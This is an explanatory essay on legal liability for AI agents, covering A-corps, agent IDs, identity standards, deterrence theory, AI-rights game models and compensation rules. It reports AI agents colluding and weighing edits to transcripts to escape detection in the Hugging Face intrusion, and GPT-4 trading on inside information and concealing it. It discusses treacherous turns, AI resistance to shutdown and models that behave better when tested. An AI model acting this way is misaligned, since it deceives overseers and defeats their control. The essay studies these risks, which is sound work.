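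The argument has a more basic gap, because a company's goals can be coherent without being distinct from another company's. Two A-corps run by the same model might share a goal and not care which of them achieves it. The registry would list them as two legal persons, so a court would fine one and the other would carry on. To deter them, the court would have to show that they were one agent, which would still require working out their goals. This is plausible, because OpenAI's agents had separate tasks in the tests before the Hugging Face intrusion and still helped one another through a shared message board.

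*The Static Agent Assumption*, a critique of the A-corp, argues that weeding out badly run companies is too slow to prevent harm and only imposes a financial penalty for it afterwards. That seems right. Human companies with feuding managers can last for decades, and an A-corp whose agents work against each other could injure many people before it went bankrupt. Its owner could also keep it alive by adding money, as parent companies do with loss-making subsidiaries.

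*The Static Agent Assumption* also objects that an agent's goals are not stable even within one task. An agent may plan deliberately at one moment and carry out steps almost mechanically at the next, when a penalty designed for a planner no longer works as intended. The paper proposes adjusting liability to the phase of the task in which the harm occurred, and tracing responsibility to the decision that set the harmful objective. A court would find this harder to apply than the A-corp, because it would have to reconstruct how the agent was working when the harm occurred.

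The A-corp handles change better when the aim is compensation. If the developer replaces the model the day after an accident, the company still owes the victim, just as a human company still owes its debts after every employee has left. Deterrence is weakened more, because the agent that bears the loss is no longer the one that chose to take the risk. Despite its objections, *The Static Agent Assumption* supports the registry, which does not depend on any theory of what agents want, and recommends that legislatures create it independently of the rest of the plan.

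### Coming back under a new name

Suppose an A-corp with £20,000 in the bank loses a lawsuit and owes £200,000. Before it closes, its AI manager sends a copy of itself, with all its memories and customer records, to a new A-corp that has the same owner. The next morning the business is running again under another number, without the debt.

Human owners have long done this with what British lawyers call phoenix companies. Under the Insolvency Act 1986, directors of a company that has gone into insolvent liquidation generally may not run another business under the same or a similar name for five years without a court's permission. That rule would do little against companies whose names are random numbers. Courts can also undo transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors, and American courts can make a new company pay an old one's debts if the new company merely continues the old one.

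Arbel and colleagues list criminals who switch identities as an important objection to their plan and promise a reply, but they reply only to other objections. Parts of an answer appear elsewhere in the article. Registration and starting capital would cost money, which would discourage people from founding thousands of companies. A new A-corp would also lack the old one's money and reputation, and a careful customer could see from the registry that the company was new.

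These measures protect money better than they stop the same manager from returning in a new company. The law on cheating creditors mostly covers property that has moved from one owner to another, but the manager's skills and memories can be in both companies at once. A legislature could instead make any A-corp that takes over another's manager or memories liable for the other's debts. It could also bar the owner from registering a new company until the old one has paid. Barring the owner would be easier to enforce because the registry already has the owner's name, while people outside the companies may be unable to tell that the two managers share a memory.

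A ban on owners fails if the registered owner is a nominee, such as a student who signs the forms for a fee. Investigators using the registry would find a real person who knows nothing about the system and has no money. Company registers already have this problem, and requiring companies to disclose their true owners helps only if somebody checks the disclosures.

A ship's owner may also hide behind shell companies, as Leibo and colleagues note, which is one reason claimants can bring claims against the ship itself. A victim could similarly claim an A-corp's assets, if it has any, when its registered owner is a front. Requiring A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital might therefore protect victims better than requiring them to register an owner.

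### Should registration be compulsory?

Some businesses would want to deal with A-corps even if the law didn't require it. A lender or a supplier awaiting payment has good reason to demand a partner it can sue. Arbel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voluntary adoption would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check the AI's credentials beforehand, and some agents would present false ones. Money launderers would prefer partners without credentials. Many ordinary businesses would also rather not check, because checking costs money and they may not be held responsible for what they don't know.

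The A-corp proposal would eventually require AI agents that take significant actions in public to use A-corps, and require businesses to check that agents comply. A business that didn't check might share liability for the harm. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving. This seems the better start, since someone who wants an agent to compare prices for their household should not have to set up a company first.

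Even a general requirement would not directly affect a criminal who runs a free model on a private computer, but it would make it harder for that criminal's agent to open an account or rent a server.

Compulsory registration also raises a privacy problem that Arbel and colleagues do not fully resolve. They compare an A-corp's credential to a credit card, which lets a shop confirm that it will be paid while the bank keeps the customer's details private unless legal process compels disclosure. But they also want ownership to be transparent and changes to it publicly recorded. If anyone can look up the owner by the company's number, the credential does not protect the owner's privacy. To protect it, the registry would have to keep owners' names in a closed part that investigators could open with legal authority.

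AI systems can be registered without making them or their companies a new kind of person. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as "legal objects", each tied to at least one existing legal person. This would give each system a thin identity and leave its status unchanged, which might make the idea acceptable in states that ban AI personhood.

### IDs for AI systems

Before the A-corp, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made a lighter proposal, which was to give each instance of an AI system an ID, roughly as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID would have one part for the system and another for the instance. It would contain or link to information such as a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

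The deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users, would issue the IDs. A saved conversation that the user reopens would keep its ID. If the user asked for a new answer and continued from both versions, each branch would get its own ID, linked to the original. A version with further training would count as a different system, also linked to the original. These rules don't require anyone to find out what an agent wants, and they deal with copying more directly than the A-corp does.

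Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records the ID of each caller. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and, with the help of the companies that run the agents, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that internet addresses might lead the police to the same person, so the IDs may only save time.

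In the home network story, a verified ID would have shown whether the mysterious agent really was a Claude agent, and which agent had started it. To do this reliably, the ID system has to prevent anyone from altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in a deployer's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures can help prevent all three, but they do not stop people from lending their IDs, or from pasting an old conversation into a new one to break the link between the two conversations.

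The main gap is agents that people run themselves, without a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service to issue IDs to these agents, modelled on one that gives websites security certificates. Services could limit what an agent without an ID may do, especially if it tries to move large sums or contact humans. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments and would have let agents without IDs keep some access.

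An ID helps a victim find a person or company to sue under existing law, but unlike an A-corp, it doesn't create a defendant or a pool of assets. For most harms, finding the owner is enough if the owner is solvent, and an ID avoids the risk of a new liability shield. IDs could also support A-corps by linking an agent to its copies. A court would need those links as evidence that a new company was the old one under another number.

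### Standards in 2026

According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), there was no infrastructure for identifying and registering agents. By December 2026 several groups were building parts of it, but none had produced the accepted standard. Edwards (2026) calls the competition among agent protocols "a land grab in progress" in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to demonstrate how businesses could identify and authorise AI agents, and to turn the results into a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026). It published a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses,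 but that the demonstration was still only planned in November. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government did not yet have a single way to establish agents' identities across its own agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

What an identifier reveals depends on what it is tied to, as two other projects show. Agent Name Service ties an agent to an internet domain name, a certificate and a public log. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, accepted it on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). Its published specifications are still drafts. A domain name can prove that two messages came from the same place without revealing who owns the domain. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the codes that identify companies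 in financial markets, proposes to tie an agent to the organisation that sent it, according to McConvey's *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (2026). This comes closer to thin identity, but only for agents that organisations send.

Neither kind of identifier shows who is liable. Blycha and colleagues observe that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A legislature could assign liability with a short rule, such as one making whoever obtains a credential liable for what agents do with it. The rule would need an exception for stolen credentials, and disputes would probably be about whether the owner had guarded them carefully enough.

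*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes unfinished arguments at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Engineers there discussed how existing identifiers blur the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. A court would face the same difficulty in the home network case.

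Flanagan worries more about the privacy of the people who use agents. Someone might ask an agent to find a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and leaves time for a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If the agent showed every airline and hotel the same identifier, those companies could combine their records and learn all of this. Using a separate identifier for each service would make that harder. The deployer would keep a list linking the identifiers in case a court asked for it. But Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal such a list or an overreaching government could demand it.

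## Would the threat of losing its assets restrain an AI system?

A court can take an AI agent's money to pay a victim whether or not the agent cares about losing it. But the threat of losing money deters the agent only if it changes what the agent does beforehand. Much of the case for giving AI systems their own assets and duties depends on whether the threat would do this.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. An offender compares the gain from an offence (G) with the chance of detection (p) multiplied by the loss that would follow (L). The threat works when

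p × L > G

Suppose a trading agent could make $40,000 by cheating a customer, with a 20% chance of being caught. That chance is realistic for human offenders. In New South Wales, legal action begins within 90 days for about 21% of thefts from a person (figures cited in Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, *Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026).

| What the agent stands to lose | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Does the threat outweigh $40,000? |
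|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $0 | No |
| $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 | Yes |
| $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 | No |

The threat of losing $500,000 stops deterring the agent once the chance of detection falls below 8%. At 5%, the agent would need more than $800,000 in assets for the threat to deter it, because a court can't take more than the agent has.

AI agents may be good at avoiding detection. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face looked into editing the transcripts that would have exposed them. In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But research on human offenders summarised by Hyland-Wood and colleagues finds that the certainty of getting caught matters more than the severity of the punishment.

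### Why both sides might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, *Virginia Law Review*, 2026) argues that legal penalties alone would not restrain a capable AI system, because under current law it has nothing to lose. The argument concerns misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what humans want, that can anticipate what others will do. These systems would also be too powerful for humans to control reliably, but not powerful enough to be sure of defeating humanity. Salib and Goldstein consider today's models weaker than that.

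Such a system would be its owner's property. If it shared 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would do better to replace it with one that shared 80%. The system could not achieve its own goals if it were shut down or retrained, so it would have a reason to resist. If it did, the police, and perhaps the army, would help the owner. The system would therefore have a reason to disable anyone who might intervene, potentially everyone.

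Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side has reason to make its attack permanent, because a weakened opponent might retaliate. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

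| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

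The exact numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. That order follows from assuming that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking is better than being struck.

In this game a court's threats don't deter the AI, because it already expects humans to switch it off. The economist George Stigler made a similar point about capital punishment. If a lesser crime is already punished by death, no heavier penalty is left to deter a worse one. But the argument applies only if the AI expects to be switched off however it behaves. An owner who keeps law-abiding agents running and switches off those that break the law gives them something to lose, even if they own nothing. The claim that AI systems without rights cannot be deterred is therefore too strong for agents doing ordinary work, though it may hold for a system whose replacement is already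 on the way.

One possible remedy is to give the AI a right not to be switched off. Humans could still make it work for them, but it would be better off than before. If the AI obeys and the humans exploit it, its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. Neither side would gain by acting differently, because the AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

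Salib and Goldstein reject this remedy because it depends too much on the numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the AI from rebelling. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so the arrangement would fail. The AI would also doubt the promise, because humans would have to give something up every day to keep it.

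### How trade is meant to change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. These rights would let AI systems and their customers both gain. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for its own goals. Today the customer could refuse to provide the computing time, and the system's owner could seize whatever it earned.

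They model a single trade as another small game. If neither side performs, each gets 1. If both perform, each gets 3. Without enforceable contracts, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither side performs. If a court makes the cheat compensate the victim, each side gets 2, so both do best by performing.

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, which can be repeated, while a decisive attack happens only once. At 3 per trade, 1,667 trades earn 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so from that point peace is worth more to both sides than war.

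Salib and Goldstein don't account for future trades being worth less than present ones, and write that doing so would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is wrong if the value of future trades shrinks at a steady rate, because the total then has a ceiling. Suppose there is a fixed chance after each trade that trading ends for good, perhaps because a developer replaces the AI. The expected total is 3 divided by that chance, so it exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the AI would have to expect trading to last more than about four and a half years. That figure depends on made-up payoffs, but any AI that expects its developer to retire it soon has little reason to value peaceful trade, so the rights would have to protect it from being retired.

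Even when trade is worth more than conflict, a side that expects to be attacked does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous, as a sign that humans intend to cooperate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also briefly suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AI systems a reason to cooperate.

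Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes humans more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings are weak evidence about AI systems, which may lack people's other reasons for avoiding war.

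### The duties that come with the rights

Once an AI system has money and contracts, a court can take some of them away. It can impose a small fine for a small breach and a large one for a serious breach, or ban the AI from a line of business, as a crooked lawyer loses a licence. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to enforce ordinary duties, such as the duty not to commit fraud, along with several meant to stop AI systems from becoming too powerful:

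- An AI system may not improve its own capabilities without human oversight. A narrower version would bar it from getting better at tasks that humans still do best.
- It may not buy weapons or political influence.
- It must disclose information to regulators, record what it uses computing power for, and cooperate with monitoring. It might also have to give regulators copies of its weights.

They would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to self-improvement or to copy themselves freely, and they take no firm position on voting.

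Penalties for seeking power would depend on how much the breach helped the AI escape human control, because often nobody would have been harmed yet. This fits the deterrence formula, which compares the penalty with the offender's gain. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter the offender. But a fine works poorly when the gain is permanent freedom from human control, because an AI that succeeded would never have to pay it.

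### Systems that do not care about money

Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine could restrain an AI system even if the system doesn't want money or fear losing it. They reason that an agent pursuing a goal will tend to avoid whatever gets in the way, just as bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins without wanting anything. Their online simulation lets readers change the legal payoffs and watch how language models respond.

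This answers the charge that Arbel and colleagues treat AI systems as human. But an agent has reason to protect money only if its goal requires money later. The money in an A-corp also isn't the agent's, and the human owner could pay it all out as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an owner might let a successful AI manager use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such a salary, a fine mainly costs the owner and may deter only the owner.

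### Systems that expect to win

To show why a strong AI might still prefer peace, Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect to get, on average, 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both do better by agreeing to divide the whole.

The same calculation looks worse for humans if the AI is likely to win. With a 95% chance of victory, the AI could expect 76% from war, while humans could expect 4%. Peace would still be better for both, but the AI would accept no less than 76%. This also limits what courts could do, because a fine that left the AI with less than it expected from war would give it a reason to fight.

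Peace also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans might, even if AI systems become better than them at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI system short of computer chips might similarly pay humans to look after its servers.

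The argument fails if the AI is short of something that humans also need to live, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They propose keeping war dangerous for the AI, for instance with an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Either might restrain an AI that would ignore the law, but both are military deterrents, and a government could build them without giving AI systems any rights.

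### Good behaviour until the AI is strong

An AI system might obey the law while it is weak, grow rich, and attack once nobody can stop it. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. Giving the system property could help it become too powerful to stop.

Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful AI could use its rights to become so strong that it no longer feared retaliation or needed trade, and could then attack. They reply that without rights it would attack straight away, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. But if humans could keep control without granting rights, and use the time to correct the AI's goals, letting it build up wealth would create a new danger. Their reply therefore depends on their game-theoretic model's prediction that conflict is almost certain without rights.

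Arbel and colleagues add that authorities can monitor and confiscate wealth held in registered companies more easily than wealth an AI gathers secretly. This reply is reasonable as long as the AI keeps its wealth in the company. They also expect that other A-corps, which profit from a stable legal order, would help to stop one that rebelled. That is doubtful if many A-corps run on the same model, because those with similar goals might join the rebel, much as OpenAI's agents helped one another before the Hugging Face intrusion.

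Salib and Goldstein also address the worry that AI rights would be impossible to take back. They expect that after a failed AI takeover, humans would unite and cancel the rights. Making the rights easy to cancel keeps humans safer, but it gives AI systems less reason to trust that the rights will last, since a well-behaved system could lose everything because of what another did.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports that some experts worry AI rights would make an off switch illegal. The paper, citing Salib and Goldstein, answers that courts already balance conflicting rights and that an off switch would be at least as feasible with AI rights as without them. This is legally plausible, since few rights are absolute. But whether the switch deters misconduct depends on when humans would use it. An AI would have a reason to behave if they used it only after serious misconduct, but if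 they also used it whenever a better model came along, the AI would face the same incentives as in the original game.

### Rich AI companies

Successful A-corps will accumulate wealth, and AI systems could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues think there is a good chance that, without A-corps, the profits from automation will instead go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also keep AI systems out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

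These remedies depend on legislators who are willing to use them, and rich companies can influence legislators. A-corps might also claim the right that American companies have to spend money on elections. The duty not to buy political influence is therefore among the most important in Salib and Goldstein's plan, and perhaps the easiest to challenge in an American court.

Deterrence also conflicts with keeping AI systems weak. An AI with $500,000 has more to lose than one with nothing. An AI with $500 billion has far more to lose in theory, but it can also hire the best lawyers and treat an ordinary fine as a business expense. Limiting the size of A-corps would help with both problems, provided that one AI system could not run hundreds of them.

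### What penalties do to language models

In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. Under pressure from its manager, the model traded illegally on inside information and then hid its reasons. Strong instructions against this behavior reduced the deception but did not end it. Later experiments have varied the penalties more systematically.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a test in which twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, chose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required the company to buy from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied.

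In another version, the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, both Google models. Five models still complied every time.

Becker's formula explains the drop. Compliance cost an extra $2,400, and an unlikely fine of $2,400 costs less than that on average. The formula does not explain why the models had obeyed when nobody had mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

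High penalties did not reliably make agents choose certified suppliers. In one version, the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, but the instructions also said that using a certified supplier was not mandatory. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, although the expected fine was much higher than the saving. That instruction may have influenced its choice more than the money did. In all these tests, the company would have paid the fine, so the results show how agents treat their employer's money, not how they would respond to a threat to their own assets.

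Other experiments have penalised the agents directly, with little success. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. When players could punish one another, humans' contributions in the last of ten rounds rose by about twelve tokens, while AI agents' contributions fell slightly, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

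*MemeEconomy* (2026) tested agents that competed for points by choosing content to post. Agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after having a post removed, compared with 34.5% after a round without a penalty. The penalties may not have caused this difference, since the agents most inclined to post harmful content would also have received the most penalties. But nine of the ten agents in a tournament would have earned more points without their harmful choices, so agents that cared consistently about their points should have changed their behavior.

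Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a simulated town whose inhabitants could steal, attack one another and set fire to buildings. All of them ran on a Grok model, because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. Sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In one of the four studies, a median of one hour of game time passed between a sanction and the same agent's next crime. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them.

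That result comes largely from one agent, which received 54 of the study's 57 sanctions and had been instructed to stir up conflict. Still, a fraudster's agent would have similar instructions. More reliable proof may have had some effect on the other agents. When victims could prove their reports from a signed record, the town had less crime in four of five paired runs. Blocking harmful actions before they took effect worked much better, and no crimes occurred in any run with strict blocking. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were testing a system they had designed, but they registered their studies in advance and published the data.

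In *Law in Silico* (2025), by contrast, simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the stated punishment became more severe. But the models were playing human beings in various countries, so the result may show only that they had learned how people are expected to react to punishment.

On this evidence, language models often respond to penalties described in their instructions, though not always in the intended direction, and they seem to learn little from penalties they have already received. None of these experiments gave an agent its own property for months and a long-term goal that depended on keeping it, the situation Salib and Goldstein have in mind. Their theory could still be right about such agents, but a legislature that granted AI systems property rights to deter them would be relying on theory.

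### What fines do to companies

Salib and Goldstein write that penalties could deter AI systems as they deter humans and companies. Arbel and colleagues cite two pieces arguing that sanctions work on companies, a magazine column by Becker and a law review article by the economist Michael Block. But in *What Works?*, a 2016 review of studies of corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found little consistent evidence that punishment alone deters it. Regular inspections combined with advice to the industry looked more promising, and a mixture of measures seemed to work best.

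Fines may deter an A-corp even less than they deter an ordinary company. A human manager who is tempted to break the law may fear prison, dismissal or disgrace, as well as a fine on the company. An AI manager may have only the fine to fear. If A-corps otherwise resemble ordinary companies, the duties to keep records and admit inspectors may restrain them more than fines would.

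## Who pays when the AI system cannot?

A court can order a company to pay $1 million, but if the company has only $100,000, the victim will collect at most $100,000. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay the whole judgment. An A-corp could easily be judgment-proof, because its owner decides how much money to put in, and software can do a lot of damage without expensive equipment.

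A lack of assets leaves the victim without full compensation and also makes accidents more likely. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes others $100,000 in losses exactly like one that causes them $30,000 in losses.

Suppose an AI company's agent drives forklift trucks in other firms' yards. Each year the agent has a 5% chance of causing an accident that does $1 million of damage to strangers. A safety monitor costing $15,000 a year would cut the chance to 2%. The expected harm would fall from $50,000 to $20,000, so the monitor saves $30,000 and is worth buying. But if the company has only $100,000 to lose, its own expected loss falls from $5,000 to $2,000. It would spend $15,000 to save $3,000, so it doesn't buy the monitor.

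The company will also take on work that costs society more than it earns. With the monitor, the work costs society $35,000 a year ($15,000 for the monitor and $20,000 in expected harm). A forklift business that earns $10,000 a year before accidents is therefore not worth running, but its owner can still expect to keep $5,000 of that.

These figures assume strict liability. Shavell shows that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care then owes nothing. Buying the monitor would remove the company's whole expected loss instead of only reducing it. The company would therefore need only $300,000 in assets before the monitor pays for itself, compared with more than $500,000 under strict liability. But the victims of a careful company would get no compensation from it.

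The company could choose to buy insurance, but nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses it would never have to bear. Insurance and the monitor together would cost $35,000 a year, compared with an expected loss of $5,000 if the company does nothing.

A legislature could change this calculation in several ways. The table applies them to the forklift company, under strict liability.

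| Rule | Yearly saving from the $15,000 monitor | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule, assets of $100,000 | $3,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $400,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $600,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, cheaper with a monitor | $30,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance at one price for everyone | $0 | No |
| A fund that pays what the company cannot | $3,000 | No |
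| Owner pays what the company cannot | $30,000, mostly the owner's | Yes |

### Minimum capital

A capital requirement gives the company more to lose. An AI manager may not care about the company's assets, so the requirement works mainly by giving the owner, who put the money in, a reason to choose safer software.

The requirement also keeps out some businesses that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected cost to others is about $100,000 a year. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would exclude an operator who could easily pay the $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) proves that the best minimum in a simple model is always lower than the possible harm. A company that could pay for almost all of an accident already behaves almost ideally, so excluding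 it does more harm than good.

The regulator would also have to estimate how much harm an AI agent might cause. It could do this for a forklift driver, but a general-purpose agent may do bookkeeping one day and operate machinery the next. If the rule required a set amount of money per company, an owner could put a hundred agents into a single company, but if it required an amount per agent, somebody would have to count the agents. The law would also have to stop the owner from taking the money out as dividends.

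### Compulsory insurance

If the forklift company had to insure itself fully, a fair premium would be $50,000 a year without the monitor and $20,000 with it, so the company would buy the monitor. It could afford the lower premium but could not meet a capital requirement of $600,000. Shavell's later article proves that the best insurance requirement works better than the best capital requirement when insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

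Insurers have a reason to inspect because their own money is at stake. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests tying premiums for AI developers to safety standards and certification, much as car insurers give discounts for safe driving. A premium might influence even an AI manager that ignores a small chance of ruin, because the premium is a certain cost.

Compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers cannot see how much care each one takes. Every company then pays the same premium, the insurer pays for every accident, and a company has no financial reason to be careful. If the insurance covers only part of the losses, paying the premium also leaves the company with less of its own money to lose. According to Shavell, the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently out of fear that it would make people careless.

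AI agents are in some ways easier to observe than human workers, since an insurer can read their logs and check that a monitor is running. But an owner can replace the model overnight, and some models behave better when a situation looks like a test. An insurer would learn more from continuous monitoring than from an annual inspection.

### Compensation funds

New York and New Jersey have funds for car accident victims who cannot collect what a court has awarded them. The EU's 2017 resolution on robots also suggested a fund. A fund for AI agents would be most useful where no one pays for insurance, as with an ownerless agent, or where no one can identify the agent.

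A fund can compensate people more cheaply than lawsuits do. Shavell cites an estimate that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid in the American tort system, with much of the rest going to lawyers. But a fund does little to prevent accidents. If every AI company pays the same levy, careful companies subsidise careless ones. The fund could charge riskier companies more, but it would need the same information as an insurer. It could also pay the victim first and then recover the money from the company or its owner, which would preserve some of their incentive to be careful.

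### Making the owner pay the rest

The law could also make the owner pay whatever the AI company cannot. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the owner has money and can control what the company does. An owner who cannot observe the company's precautions has less influence over them, and some owners would keep their own assets low to avoid the liability.

The law could instead make the developer pay. *Liability for robots II* (2022) describes a rule proposed by Hay and Spier under which the manufacturer pays if the user who caused the harm is insolvent. A developer that hosts its own model could respond by refusing uninsured customers, but one that has published its model for anyone to download could not, because it does not know who is using it.

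Novelli (2022), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, worries that strict liability would discourage companies from making AI systems, or customers from buying them. Novelli imagines a system that sells used cars and discovers by itself that misleading advertisements work. Negligence law may not help the victims, because neither the developer nor the user could have predicted what the system would do. Novelli therefore suggests that giving AI systems legal personality and separate assets might secure payment for creditors.

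It is right to discourage a business that does more harm than good, as the $10,000 forklift business does. Novelli's concern is more convincing for very large losses that nobody could have foreseen, because liability cannot make an owner guard against them. But somebody has to bear those losses too, and a developer with millions of customers can usually do so more easily than a victim can.

### Roman slaves and their owners' debts

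Roman law had to decide how much an owner should pay for the acts of enslaved people, who ran shops and ships but were not legal persons. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) compares this with AI, but stresses that enslaved people were human beings and that Roman law is not a blueprint.

In early Roman law, an owner could profit from a slave's business deals without being bound by them, so suppliers became reluctant to deal with slaves. As conquest brought more slaves to Rome after the second century BC, the magistrates in charge of lawsuits, called praetors, gradually gave suppliers six kinds of claim against owners.

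The best known of these claims concerned the peculium, a fund that a slave managed but that legally belonged to the owner. If the slave ran up debts, the owner had to pay them only up to the value of the fund. But an owner who had ordered a deal, or had put the slave in charge of a shop or ship, owed the full debt for deals within that authority. An owner who had gained from a deal could also be liable because of that gain, even without knowing about the deal.

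The peculium limited an owner's liability for a slave's contracts, but not for wrongs such as theft or damage to property. For those, Roman law let the owner either pay the penalty or hand the slave over to the victim, which was called noxal surrender. The jurist Gaius explained that it would be unfair for a slave's wrongdoing to cost the owner more than the loss of the slave. If the owner sold the slave before the lawsuit, the liability passed to the buyer. An owner who had known about the wrong and could have prevented it lost the option of surrender and had to pay in full.

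Leibo and colleagues describe a "digital peculium", which would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover any damage it might cause, similar to money held in escrow. This goes beyond the Roman peculium because it could cover injuries to strangers as well as business debts.

That difference matters if the fund also caps what the owner owes, because a cap is easier to justify for contracts than for accidents. A Roman supplier could ask about the peculium before giving a slave credit, and a modern supplier could look up an A-corp's capital. A passer-by hit by a forklift truck had no such chance. Shavell similarly argues that capital and insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a company can harm only its own customers, because customers can take the risk into account before they buy.

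Noxal surrender would work badly for software. An owner could hand over one copy of an agent and keep using another. The surrender would cost the owner nothing unless it included every copy, along with the agent's money and customer accounts. If the agent ran on a free model, the software itself might be worth nothing to the victim.

### When separate liability helps victims

Wagner, a German law professor, argues in *Robot, Inc* (2019) that AI will call into question how the law divides responsibility between manufacturers and suppliers on one side and owners and users on the other. Wagner's earlier *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) explains the economics. The same software controls every robot in a fleet, and its manufacturer may be the only party that can prevent accidents. If the robot were liable instead of the people behind it, manufacturers and users could pass the cost of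 accidents on to victims and would lose their reason to take care.

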